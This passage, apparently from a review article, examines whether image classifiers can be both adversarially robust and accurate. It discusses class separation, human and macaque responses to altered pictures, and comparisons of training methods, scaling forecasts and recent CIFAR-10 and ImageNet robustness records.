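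Part of that gap comes from how the pictures were selected, because when two networks give a picture different labels, at least one must disagree with any given person. On pictures made to cause disagreement between other pairs of networks, the four networks matched a person's answers better than chance, but still less well than other people did. Robust networks therefore seem to draw the line between classes in different places from people, even where people largely agree.

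### Where the objection applies

The table compares the radii in the trials with half the smallest distance between differently labelled training images, which is the limit for perfect robustness on those images.

| Dataset | Radius used by Yang and colleagues | Half the smallest distance | Evidence that people change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.37 | At 0.3 and 0.4; 0.1 not tested |
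| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 27/255 | At 8/255 for up to about 7% of images; more at larger radii |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 12/255 | Not tested in these trials |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 23/255 | Not tested in these trials |

The objection that small changes can alter the label people give applies to the many MNIST studies that use a radius of 0.3, but probably not to the claim at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it applies at the radius in dispute.

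SVHN is harder to judge. An attacker with a radius of 8/255 can erase a house number that differs from its background by no more than 16 brightness levels, so dim photographs may be vulnerable. Addepalli and colleagues found that an image's contrast affects whether a label-changing perturbation exists. In Restricted ImageNet, a radius of about one brightness level can hardly change what people see. Tramèr and colleagues mention a perturbation that made a cat from the full ImageNet collection look like a shower curtain print, but its radius was 16/255, more than twelve times as large.

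Even on CIFAR-10, label changes probably explain only part of the trade-off. If people reject the original label on about 7% of the attacked images, a classifier that always agreed with them would have about 93% robust accuracy, far above what networks achieve. Clean accuracy also starts to fall at much smaller radii. Tsipras and colleagues measured a loss even at 2/255, and changes of two brightness levels are very unlikely to make a horse look like a dog.

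A label-changing perturbation does not by itself force a loss of clean accuracy. If the data distribution never produces the altered image, a classifier can give it any label without making a mistake on unmodified images. Training could still cause a loss if the network has to learn that a picture with a deer's features is a frog. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training fell from 81.12% to 64.93% when they doubled the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255. They blame such conflicts for the drop, but the larger radius also makes the task harder in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

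### Three ways to repair the definition

The simplest reply is to use smaller radii, for a whole dataset or for individual images. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) prove that a radius even slightly too large for the data can make the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of all inputs. They propose setting each image's radius to a fixed fraction of its distance to the nearest image with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, the balls around images with different labels cannot overlap.

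In ℓ∞ distance, this proposal would make the problem worse. Half the average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image is about 0.5 for MNIST and 61/255 for CIFAR-10. With perturbations that large, an attacker could turn a typical MNIST digit almost uniformly grey and change the class of many photographs. A smaller fraction of the distance would avoid this, but researchers would need human labels to choose it.

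A second reply, from Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, is to define adversarial error so that it counts only attacks that leave people's label unchanged. They prove that if people's labels are the best possible ones, a classifier that minimises any weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial error is also as accurate as possible, so there is no trade-off. Under the usual definition, their proof also requires that the best classifier's label never changes within ε of an image. Some classifier meets this condition on separated data, but people's own labels do not meet it on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

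The new definition makes the result rather easy to obtain because it assigns people no adversarial error. It doesn't settle whether a network can learn to answer as people do, but it does lead to fairer tests. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for humans rose to 96.46%.

Addepalli and colleagues apply a similar idea during training. At larger radii, they alternate between two kinds of attack. They use a learned measure of visual similarity in one kind to keep the picture looking like its original class, and they let the network partly change its answer for the other. They report better robust accuracy than earlier methods at 8/255 and 16/255.

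The third reply is to judge a classifier by the right label for the altered image. Bubeck and colleagues had already used such a definition, and Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, turn it into a training goal. Let p(x) be the true label probabilities for an image x, q(x) the network's probabilities, and D a distance between the two. The usual robust error is the average over images of

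the largest D( p(x), q(x′) ) for any x′ within the radius,

and they replace p(x) with p(x′). A network that knows the true probabilities everywhere then has zero error, which the usual definition does not guarantee.

Nobody knows p(x′) for altered photographs, but Pang and colleagues prove that the new error lies between |R − C| and R + C, where R is the usual robust error and C is the average over images of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. If C is 0.1 and R is 0.3, the new error is between 0.2 and 0.4. If training then lowers R to zero, the new error is exactly 0.1. The usual training goal is therefore a good substitute for the new one when C is small, but once R falls below C, lowering it further can make the network worse. Measuring C for photographs would require asking people to label many altered pictures.

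## Human vision as proof that robust and accurate classifiers exist

Prach and Lampert offer human vision as proof that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, noting that researchers use people's labels as the "ground truth" of datasets.

The argument has three premises.

1. People label ordinary pictures accurately.
2. No change within the perturbation radius makes them give a wrong label.
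3. A person looking at a picture counts as a classifier.

If its premises hold, the argument from human vision avoids two weaknesses of the argument from class separation. First, it does not require an inference from 50,000 collected images to all possible ones, because people can also label new photographs. Second, the classifier in the separation theorem needs a complete catalogue of images, whereas the brain classifies images robustly and accurately despite its limited size. Human vision would therefore show that a finite machine can be both robust and accurate, but not that a network can learn to be so from a dataset.

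Premise 2 can apply only to ordinary pictures, because people must change their answer at some point as a photograph of a cat gradually fades into one of a dog.

Everyday experience is also weak evidence for premise 2, because people rarely see pictures that someone has altered to mislead them. Networks, too, cope well with changes that aren't designed to fool them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made changes that fooled two test networks on 57% to 89% of images. When they flipped the same changes upside down before adding them, the networks changed their answer on fewer than 1.5% of images. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether people have adversarial examples at an ℓ∞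 radius of 0.01, though they think it very unlikely that people do.

### What people do with altered pictures

Elsayed and colleagues built their images by attacking ten networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They used a perturbation radius of 32/255 and, for some of the networks, blurred the outer parts of each picture, as the eye does. They showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupt further processing. The participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

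People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the upside-down changes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently from the same data. In another test, neither available label was right. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that had been altered to look like a dog to networks. They picked the label the attack targeted more than half the time, so the changes did more than hide the object.

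Elsayed and colleagues judged that their changes generally did not alter the label a person would give without a time limit. But some effect remains. Veerabadran and colleagues ran a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit and measured an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the upside-down changes. They suspect that the changes partly cause this difference by covering up useful details.

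In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. Each of three experiments had about 390 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side. In one experiment, they might see two versions of an omelette and choose which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

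This shows that people are slightly sensitive to changes of two brightness levels, but not that such changes make them mislabel pictures. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered pictures and asked for a label, they made few mistakes even when the changes were as large as 16/255. A slight preference between two pictures of omelettes affects the label only if people were already close to choosing a different one.

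Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained far larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. They showed 119 people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine labels. At an ℓ2 radius of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the attack aimed at a particular label, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Attacks on ordinary networks at the same radius had almost no effect on people's answers, and varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

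The table converts the ℓ2 radii into brightness levels, assuming the change is spread evenly over each image's 150,528 values. It also includes an experiment on monkeys.

| Study | Subjects | Largest change | Viewing time | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 people | 32 levels | 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped changes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | About 390 people per experiment | 2 to 16 levels | Unlimited | 52% chose the predicted picture at 2 levels |
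| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 people | ℓ2 of 30, about 20 levels | 200 ms | About 90% of answers changed |
| Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* | 21 recording sites in a macaque's brain | ℓ2 of 1 to 10, about 0.7 to 7 levels | 100 ms | Sites slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks |

The 90% figure is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it looks, because an ℓ2 radius of 30 is large. Guo and colleagues note that above 20, pasting in another object is enough to fool people. Still, at size 30, neither random noise nor blending in part of another photograph affected people's labels, so using the robust networks revealed changes that cruder methods miss.

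Gaziv and colleagues used the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues claim robustness on that dataset at a radius of about one brightness level, so a result at 20 levels has little relevance to their claim.

Premise 2 has better support at very small radii. Guo and colleagues showed people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, people were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People who cannot tell two pictures apart have no basis for labelling them differently. However, the participants saw each picture for only a tenth of a second, and the usual CIFAR-10 radius allows changes about twelve times as large per value.

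### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

The experiment on monkeys came closer to a direct attack on a biological visual system. Guo and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps primates recognise objects. For each recording site, they measured

(largest change in response within the radius) ÷ (normal spread of responses across pictures).

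The researchers fitted a network to the recordings, attacked it, showed the monkey the altered pictures, and used the monkey's responses to improve the network for the next day. After six days, the recorded sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. One site normally responded most strongly to pressure gauges. A change of only 2.5 made it respond just as strongly to dogs.

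These measurements are lower bounds on the neurons' sensitivity, because the fitted network only approximated the brain, while the attacks on the artificial units used exact gradients. Guo and colleagues therefore ask how primate vision can seem so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. They suggest that either primate vision isn't robust, or some later process corrects the errors.

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that the sensitivity of individual neurons doesn't show whether vision as a whole is robust. Suppose a label depends on the average response of 1,000 neurons. An attack that shifts ten of them by 5 units each moves the average by only 0.05, while one that shifts all of them by 0.5 units moves it by 0.5. So robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust label. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the altered pictures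 did not fool the monkey, but nobody tested this.

Later work leaves that question open. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) altered pictures to shift the activity of small groups of neural sites in three macaques in directions chosen beforehand. The typical shift was about two thirds of a site's normal range. The altered pictures looked nearly unchanged to the researchers, who did not test whether the monkeys saw a difference. They suggest that many patterns of activity may go with the same percept, in which case perception could be stable even though an attacker can easily change the neurons' activity.

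### Unequal attacks

An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer and change all the pixels accordingly. Nobody can do this with a brain, so participants in these experiments see images built to fool a network, and the researchers hope the images will also fool people.

In Reznik's experiment, the robust networks matched people's answers only about half the time on pictures built against those networks, but 65% to 72% of the time on pictures built against other networks. A system looks more robust when tested on pictures built against other systems, and most experiments on people use only such pictures.

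A fairer comparison tests networks, like people, on images built to fool a different network. At 2/255, Veerabadran and colleagues found that such changes steered a network's choice 85.3% of the time, compared with 52% for people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested their images on a second robust network of the same design as the one they had attacked, and people needed a change about twice as large as that network did for the same effect. People were more robust than the networks in both studies, but the comparison still favours people, since two networks of the same design resemble each other more than either resembles a brain.

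Directly measuring how each pixel value affects a person's answers is impractical. Distinguishing a 52% preference from guessing with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 answers. A single step of an attack on one picture would require this for each of 150,528 values. That comes to 376 million answers, or about 24 years at one answer every two seconds without a break.

A practical attack would need a model of the person, like the one Guo and colleagues fitted to the macaque. Researchers would collect one person's labels for thousands of pictures, fit a network to them, attack the network, show the person the resulting pictures and use the new answers to improve the network. Guo and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind. Their attack on the macaque became 2.7 times as effective at the smallest radius between the second and sixth days.

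Parts of such an attack already exist. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati and Soudjani (2019) attacked a network using an evolutionary search, which tries a batch of changes, keeps the best and varies them. People guided the search by judging how similar the pictures looked. A similar search could target people instead.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that models of human brain activity built on robust networks respond to targeted changes in a brain-like way, while those built on ordinary networks do not. But even a good model may predict effects poorly. In the 2025 macaque experiments, Gaziv and colleagues achieved smaller and less precise effects than their model predicted. When they simulated the procedure with an artificial "monkey", precision still fell fivefold between prediction and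 test, even with as much data as all of ImageNet.

Full access to a biological system might reveal weaknesses that attacks designed for other systems miss. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulation of 45,669 neurons wired like those in a fly's visual system. A trained decoder used the neurons' activity to predict whether an approaching object would hit the fly. The decoder still worked with flicker and fog, but it missed collisions when the object's surface was repainted in a calculated pattern.

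The pattern reversed the same motion cue as a known illusion, in which a moving image seems to move backwards when light and dark swap between frames. The illusion works on real flies, monkeys and people. The attack therefore relied on a weakness that animals plausibly share, although nobody has shown the calculated patterns to a fly. The changes to the surface were also large, and judging motion is a different task from labelling photographs.

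Failed attacks are therefore weaker evidence of robust accuracy in people than in networks. Premise 2 depends partly on the fact that nobody has been able to test people as severely.

### When people can be wrong

If the correct label is whatever people say, people can never be wrong. Premise 2 is then true by definition, and premise 1 nearly so, but we learn nothing about vision from either. Elsayed and colleagues make this point when they insist that an adversarial example must cause a mistake, not merely a difference from human judgement, since otherwise no one could construct an adversarial example for people.

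They avoid this circularity by using the label people gave the original picture as the correct label for the altered one. People can then be wrong, as they were on some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images of Bartoldson and colleagues, who report that extra time did not always help. But this method also marks people wrong when they correctly notice that a perturbation has changed the label.

A more useful distinction is between a person's quick answer and what many people agree on after a careful look. Elsayed and colleagues show a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake, but that people with time to study it mostly recognised. The hurried viewers were wrong by the standard of careful human judgement, which does not depend on their own answers. That standard doesn't help if the careful viewers might be wrong too. Elsayed and colleagues say that testing people without a time limit would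 require a better source of correct labels than human judgement.

Such a source often exists for an unaltered photograph, because there is a fact about which animal stood in front of the camera. Someone who photographs a cat knows that it is a cat even if the picture is blurred, so Premise 1 is testable. For an altered photograph there may be no such fact, since no real scene produced the picture. The claim that a cat photograph with a few changed pixels is still a photograph of that cat becomes less convincing as the changes grow.

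Taking the majority answer from many people removes accidental errors but not shared ones. If five people are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. But if a change to an image misleads most of them in the same way, as in the experiment with robust networks, the majority is wrong too.

A majority vote can even strengthen an attack's weak effect. When each answer follows the attack 52% of the time, the majority of 2,500 independent answers follows it about 98% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly warn that a change with little effect on any individual could reliably affect a population. This hardly matters for clear pictures, because almost everyone labels them correctly anyway. But when people are evenly split on a picture, a panel could be less robust than its members.

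### Whether a person is the same kind of classifier

One objection to premise 3 is that people and image classifiers do different tasks. A network usually processes the whole picture once, while a person moves their eyes, sees sharply only near the centre of gaze, and can look again before answering. The brain also has many connections from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, which most networks lack.

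Some of these differences may well make people more robust. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the eye cannot detect fine detail away from the centre of gaze, so changes there may have no effect. *Foveation* (2026), a review of work on this uneven sharpness, cites experiments that suggest a link between peripheral vision and adversarial training. People confuse pictures made with a model of peripheral vision in much the same way as those made with robust networks. But networks trained on pictures processed to imitate peripheral vision improved at detecting objects, not at classifying them.

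Eye movements alone do not seem to be a strong defence. In a 2025 study, Gaziv and colleagues imitated eye movements by showing macaques eight parts of a scene in turn, each for about 180 milliseconds and each with its own calculated change. The changes affected the neurons nearly as much as they did with separate pictures (2.9 units compared with 3.2). However, the attacker has to know in advance where the animal will look.

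Elsayed and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why people with unlimited time usually resist their images. The brain's feedback connections may make people more robust, or people may be just as vulnerable to other changes that attacks on networks without such connections do not find. Images made by attacking robust networks strongly affect people even when shown for 800 milliseconds. This fits the second explanation better, but the attacks used a radius at which the images may have changed class.

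Veerabadran and colleagues add that people learn from much richer experience than a collection of labelled photographs, use vision for many purposes and understand scenes in three dimensions. These differences are a good reason to doubt that training on CIFAR-10 can produce human-like robustness, but they don't show that such a classifier can't exist, since one example is enough to prove existence, however it came about. When people label a picture on a screen, their answer depends on the same pixel values that a network receives, even if they use past experience or several glances to reach it.

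The reply works less well for the option to answer "unsure". Robust accuracy counts every failure to give the right label as an error, so people who can decline to label difficult pictures have an easier task. Forcing a choice can bias experiments in the opposite direction. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess the labels that networks give to strange images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses among a few options, and reports that the agreement fell to near chance when experiments controlled for such factors.

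A better design would require everyone to answer and also record their confidence. Reznik and colleagues did this and found that the majority answer of other people matched about 93% of the answers participants called certain, compared with 85% to 87% of all answers. Confidence therefore helps identify the pictures people agree on.

People also give different answers to the same picture on different occasions, whereas the definition of robust accuracy assumes that a classifier always gives the same picture the same label. Participants in a study by Guo and colleagues recognised the difference between two obviously different pictures only 97.4% of the time. If robust accuracy required a correct answer on literally every altered version of a picture, someone who makes one mistake in a thousand answers would score zero, because they would eventually mislabel one of the countless versions. The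 natural remedy is to count the label that a person gives most often to each picture.

With that remedy, a person or a panel with a fixed voting rule counts as a classifier, but someone still has to measure its clean and robust accuracy on the same pictures at the same radius. The CIFAR-10 trial comes closest to doing this. Its estimate of human robust accuracy is about 90% at 8/255, well above the best network's 75%. The attack in that trial targeted a network, so the true human figure could be lower. Human vision is therefore a fairly good reason to expect that more robust classifiers are possible at that radius, but it does not prove that a perfect one exists.

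## What trained networks have achieved

The separation theorem guarantees that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that a neural network of practical size can compute it. To test whether one can, Yang and colleagues trained networks of standard designs with access to the test images.

At the radii used for the separation measurements, robust accuracy reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was at least 99.99% on all three. Ordinary networks can therefore represent a function that is almost perfectly accurate and robust on these images, at least against the attack used. This was not certain beforehand, because adversarial training had worked badly on the small networks of Mądry and colleagues.

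But the result is for images that the networks were trained on. The CIFAR-10 network has roughly 56 million adjustable numbers, more than 900 for every image in the dataset, so it could have stored the right answer for each image without learning what cats look like. Finding out whether it learned anything more general would require a test on a third set of images, which Yang and colleagues don't report.

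Standard adversarial training already comes close to the same result on the training images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it reached 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on the training set. On the test set, the same network had 83.51% clean accuracy and 43.51% robust accuracy. So there is hardly any trade-off between robustness and accuracy on the training images, and most of the loss appears on new ones.

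### Training methods compared

Yang and colleagues compared six training methods to see how smooth the resulting networks are and how well they generalize.

- Ordinary training minimises the loss on unmodified images.
- Gradient regularization adds a penalty when the loss changes steeply with the pixel values.
- Locally linear regularization adds a penalty when the loss near an image departs from a straight line.
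- Adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked images.
- Robust self-training (RST) minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the loss on attacked images.
- TRADES minimises L(f(x), y) + β · [maximum over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))].

The second term of the TRADES loss compares the network's prediction for the attacked image with its prediction for the original, regardless of the correct label. β multiplies this term, so a larger β puts more weight on smoothness.

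They also measured smoothness directly. For each test image, a ten-step search looked for a nearby image that maximised

(total change in the scores) ÷ (ℓ∞ distance moved),

and the average over all test images is the measured Lipschitz constant. A lower constant means a smoother network. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where each gap is the accuracy on training images minus the accuracy on test images, in percentage points.

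| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 | 6.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 | 14.16 | 3.94 |
| Locally linear regularization | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 | 8.56 | 4.50 |
| RST, λ = 0.5 | 85.11% | 39.58% | 20.67 | 14.79 | 36.26 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 | 16.33 | 49.94 |
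| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 | 14.80 | 44.60 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 | 14.47 | 42.65 |

TRADES with β = 6 produced the smoothest and most robust network but lowered clean accuracy by about 9 points. The methods that give real robustness also have by far the largest robust gaps, the differences between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. A small gap is not in itself a sign of success, since ordinary training has a gap of zero only because the attack succeeds on every training and test image.

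The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is much larger on some datasets than on others. On MNIST, the larger of two networks trained with TRADES at β = 6 had 99.59% clean accuracy and 98.73% robust accuracy, while ordinary training gave 99.51% clean accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points and raised robust accuracy from 7.89% to 82.25%.

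### Is smoothness the explanation?

Yang and colleagues concluded that smoothness is "mostly correlated" with robust accuracy, but a NeurIPS reviewer of their paper pointed to exceptions. With the smaller MNIST network, TRADES at β = 6 had the lowest local Lipschitz constant, 2.87, but its robust accuracy of 93.68% was below the 97.21% of adversarial training, which had a constant of 8.84. On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularization had a lower constant than TRADES at β = 1 (887 versus 2,145) but also lower robust accuracy (62.14% versus 79.90%).

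In another exception on CIFAR-10, gradient regularization and TRADES at β = 1 have almost the same constant, but TRADES has twice the robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but these are probably too large.

The exceptions don't contradict the theorem, which requires both slowly changing scores and a wide margin between the right class's score and the others. A network that gave every picture the same scores would have a constant of zero and be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The measured constant doesn't include the margin, so it can't predict robust accuracy by itself. The reviewer kept the original rating after reading the reply and wanted more analysis of why existing methods fail.

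Another reviewer objected that the attack was too weak because it took only ten steps. Yang and colleagues had repeated the comparison in an appendix with a stronger attack, which targets each wrong label in turn and takes 20 steps for each. Under this attack, the accuracy of TRADES at β = 6 fell from 48.58% to 46.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.12% to 52.82% on SVHN. The accuracy of locally linear regularization fell further on CIFAR-10, from 22.05% to 14.58%. The order of the best methods hardly changed. The reviewer accepted the evaluation but still found the discussion of generalization weak.

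### What dropout changed

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve generalization with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. This makes it harder for the network to rely on a few units that happen to fit the training images. They switched off 50% of units on SVHN and 20% on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the result without dropout and then with it.

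| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.68% → 93.05% | 54.17% → 57.90% | 16.51 → 11.68 |
| SVHN, RST (λ = 2) | 92.39% → 95.19% | 51.39% → 55.22% | 23.17 → 17.59 |
| SVHN, TRADES (β = 6) | 91.83% → 93.46% | 58.12% → 63.24% | 5.20 → 3.30 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.51% → 85.20% | 43.51% → 43.07% | 26.23 → 31.59 |
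| CIFAR-10, RST (λ = 2) | 83.87% → 85.49% | 41.75% → 40.24% | 23.80 → 34.45 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 6) | 84.46% → 84.69% | 48.58% → 52.32% | 13.05 → 8.13 |

On SVHN, dropout improved all three methods on every measure. This is good evidence that at least part of the trade-off comes from the training method, since the data stayed the same while clean and robust accuracy both rose. On CIFAR-10, only TRADES improved on every measure. Adversarial training and RST gained clean accuracy but became slightly less robust and less smooth, although Yang and colleagues write that dropout lowers the Lipschitz constant of all methods.

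Dropout also narrowed the robust gap of TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 42.65 to 26.49 points, but mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell from 91% to 79%. Robust accuracy on new images rose by fewer than 4 points. On SVHN, the remaining gap is only 6 points, but the network is robust on just 69% of its training images, so closing the gap would still leave it far from the perfect classifier in the theorem.

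### Does separation predict robustness?

If poor class separation limited networks, datasets with better separated classes should be easier to defend. The table compares the four datasets. Its distances are from each training image to the nearest one of another class, divided by the perturbation radius.

| Dataset | Smallest distance ÷ ε | Average distance ÷ ε | Robust accuracy, TRADES (β = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
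| Restricted ImageNet | 36 | 98 | 82.13% |
| MNIST (larger network) | 7.4 | 9.9 | 98.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.8 | 15.5 | 48.58% |
| SVHN | 3.0 | 8.5 | 58.12% |

Class separation relative to the radius is more than twice as large in CIFAR-10 as in SVHN, but the same method gives lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is also true with the stronger attack and with dropout. The greater difficulty of labeling photographs than house numbers doesn't fully explain the difference. Among images that each network labels correctly without an attack, about 58% are still labeled correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 63% on SVHN. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have almost the same ratio of smallest distance to radius, but their robust accuracies differ by 50 percentage points.

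A comparison of four datasets that differ in many ways is inconclusive. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) ran a more controlled test. They altered the pixels of a dataset while keeping its pictures recognisable and its labels unchanged, then trained and tested new networks on the altered images.

For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes every pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

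new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

At p = 2, the images are unchanged. At p = 16, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes about 0.09. From p = 2 to p = 16, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Ordinary networks kept almost the same clean accuracy, so the images had not become much harder to recognise.

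Saturating ordinary photographs does not defend a classifier against attack. Saturation turns a pixel value of 0.49 into 0.19 and a value of 0.51 into 0.81, so an attacker who can alter the photograph beforehand needs only a tiny change to produce a large change in the saturated image.

The original CIFAR-10 images already pass the separation test at 8/255, so the theorem applies to the collected images both before and after saturation. Saturation still nearly doubled robust accuracy. The pixel values therefore affect how hard a robust classifier is to learn, even when one exists.

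Distance may be part of that. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy generally rose with the distance between classes. But they also made versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes, one by blurring the digits and two by reducing the contrast. At one such distance, networks resisted attacks on 91.3% of the blurred digits, 94.6% of the original digits with reduced contrast, and 98.6% of digits that had only two pixel values. The highest failure rate was about six times the lowest, even though the distance between classes was the same.

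A similar comparison used Fashion-MNIST and a version showing only the outlines of the clothes. Ordinary networks found the outlines harder to classify, with 88.3% clean accuracy compared with 92.7% on the full pictures. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 points on the full pictures but by only 1.1 points on the outlines, where robust accuracy reached 86.6%. The difficulty of classifying images and the difficulty of doing so robustly can evidently vary separately.

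### The 2024 scaling forecast

Later researchers raised robust accuracy mainly by using larger networks and far more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much this approach could improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets, a common type of image network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training images came from generators that imitate CIFAR-10, and most runs used 5 million to 100 million images.

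They fitted the results with formulas that, for a perfect image generator, reduce to

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the remaining loss into a robust accuracy of about 90%, which became their forecast for unlimited computing power.

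The formulas worked well near the sizes tested. They implied that the earlier record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computing power used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computing power, beat it by about one point. The largest new network reached 93.68% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, was 73.71%, compared with the previous record of 71.07%.

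The long-range forecast is much less certain. Matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The record network needed a little over 10^21, so the forecast extends the curve to nearly a billion times as much computation. The plateau also applies only to WideResNets trained in one way. It is close to the team's estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images, which makes it more plausible, but that estimate came from a small trial.

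If the forecast is right, more data and computing power alone won't produce the perfect classifier described by the separation theorem at 8/255. That could be because some attacked images no longer show their original class, or because this training method has a limit of its own, and the curve is consistent with both explanations.

### The best results since then

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the next record by modifying a network that had already been adversarially trained. The method calculates the average of each of the network's internal features over the training images, then replaces a feature with its average whenever the two are close. Small variations around the average carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. The change raised the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no change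 in clean accuracy.

Part of the gain may not be real. Small changes to a feature have no effect on the output within the range that the method flattens, so an attack that follows the network's gradients gets no guidance there. AutoAttack is a strong test, but an attack designed for this method might find harmful changes that AutoAttack missed.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues obtained a better balance between robustness and accuracy with a different type of network, the vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns which ones to combine.

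| Network | Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Amini and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The transformer's robust accuracy is 0.3 points lower than that of the record-holding network, but its clean accuracy is about 2 points higher. A smaller transformer with less training had 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% robust accuracy, and both scores rose when Wu and colleagues enlarged the network or trained it for longer.

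Generated images had an even larger effect. In a shorter experiment, a transformer trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy. When nine tenths of the training images were generated, clean accuracy was 94.40% and robust accuracy was 73.77%. Both rose by about 17 points on the same test images, which would not usually happen if the two goals conflicted, so the low scores without generated images must have come mostly from training.

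Progress on the main public leaderboard, RobustBench, has slowed. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the newest network there dated from 2024, and the networks of Amini and colleagues still held first place on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the leaderboard does not include every result. A very large transformer, trained adversarially on a web-scale image collection, beat the ImageNet record of its time by 11.4 percentage points. If that record was the 59.56% that Amini and colleagues started from, the transformer reached about 71%.

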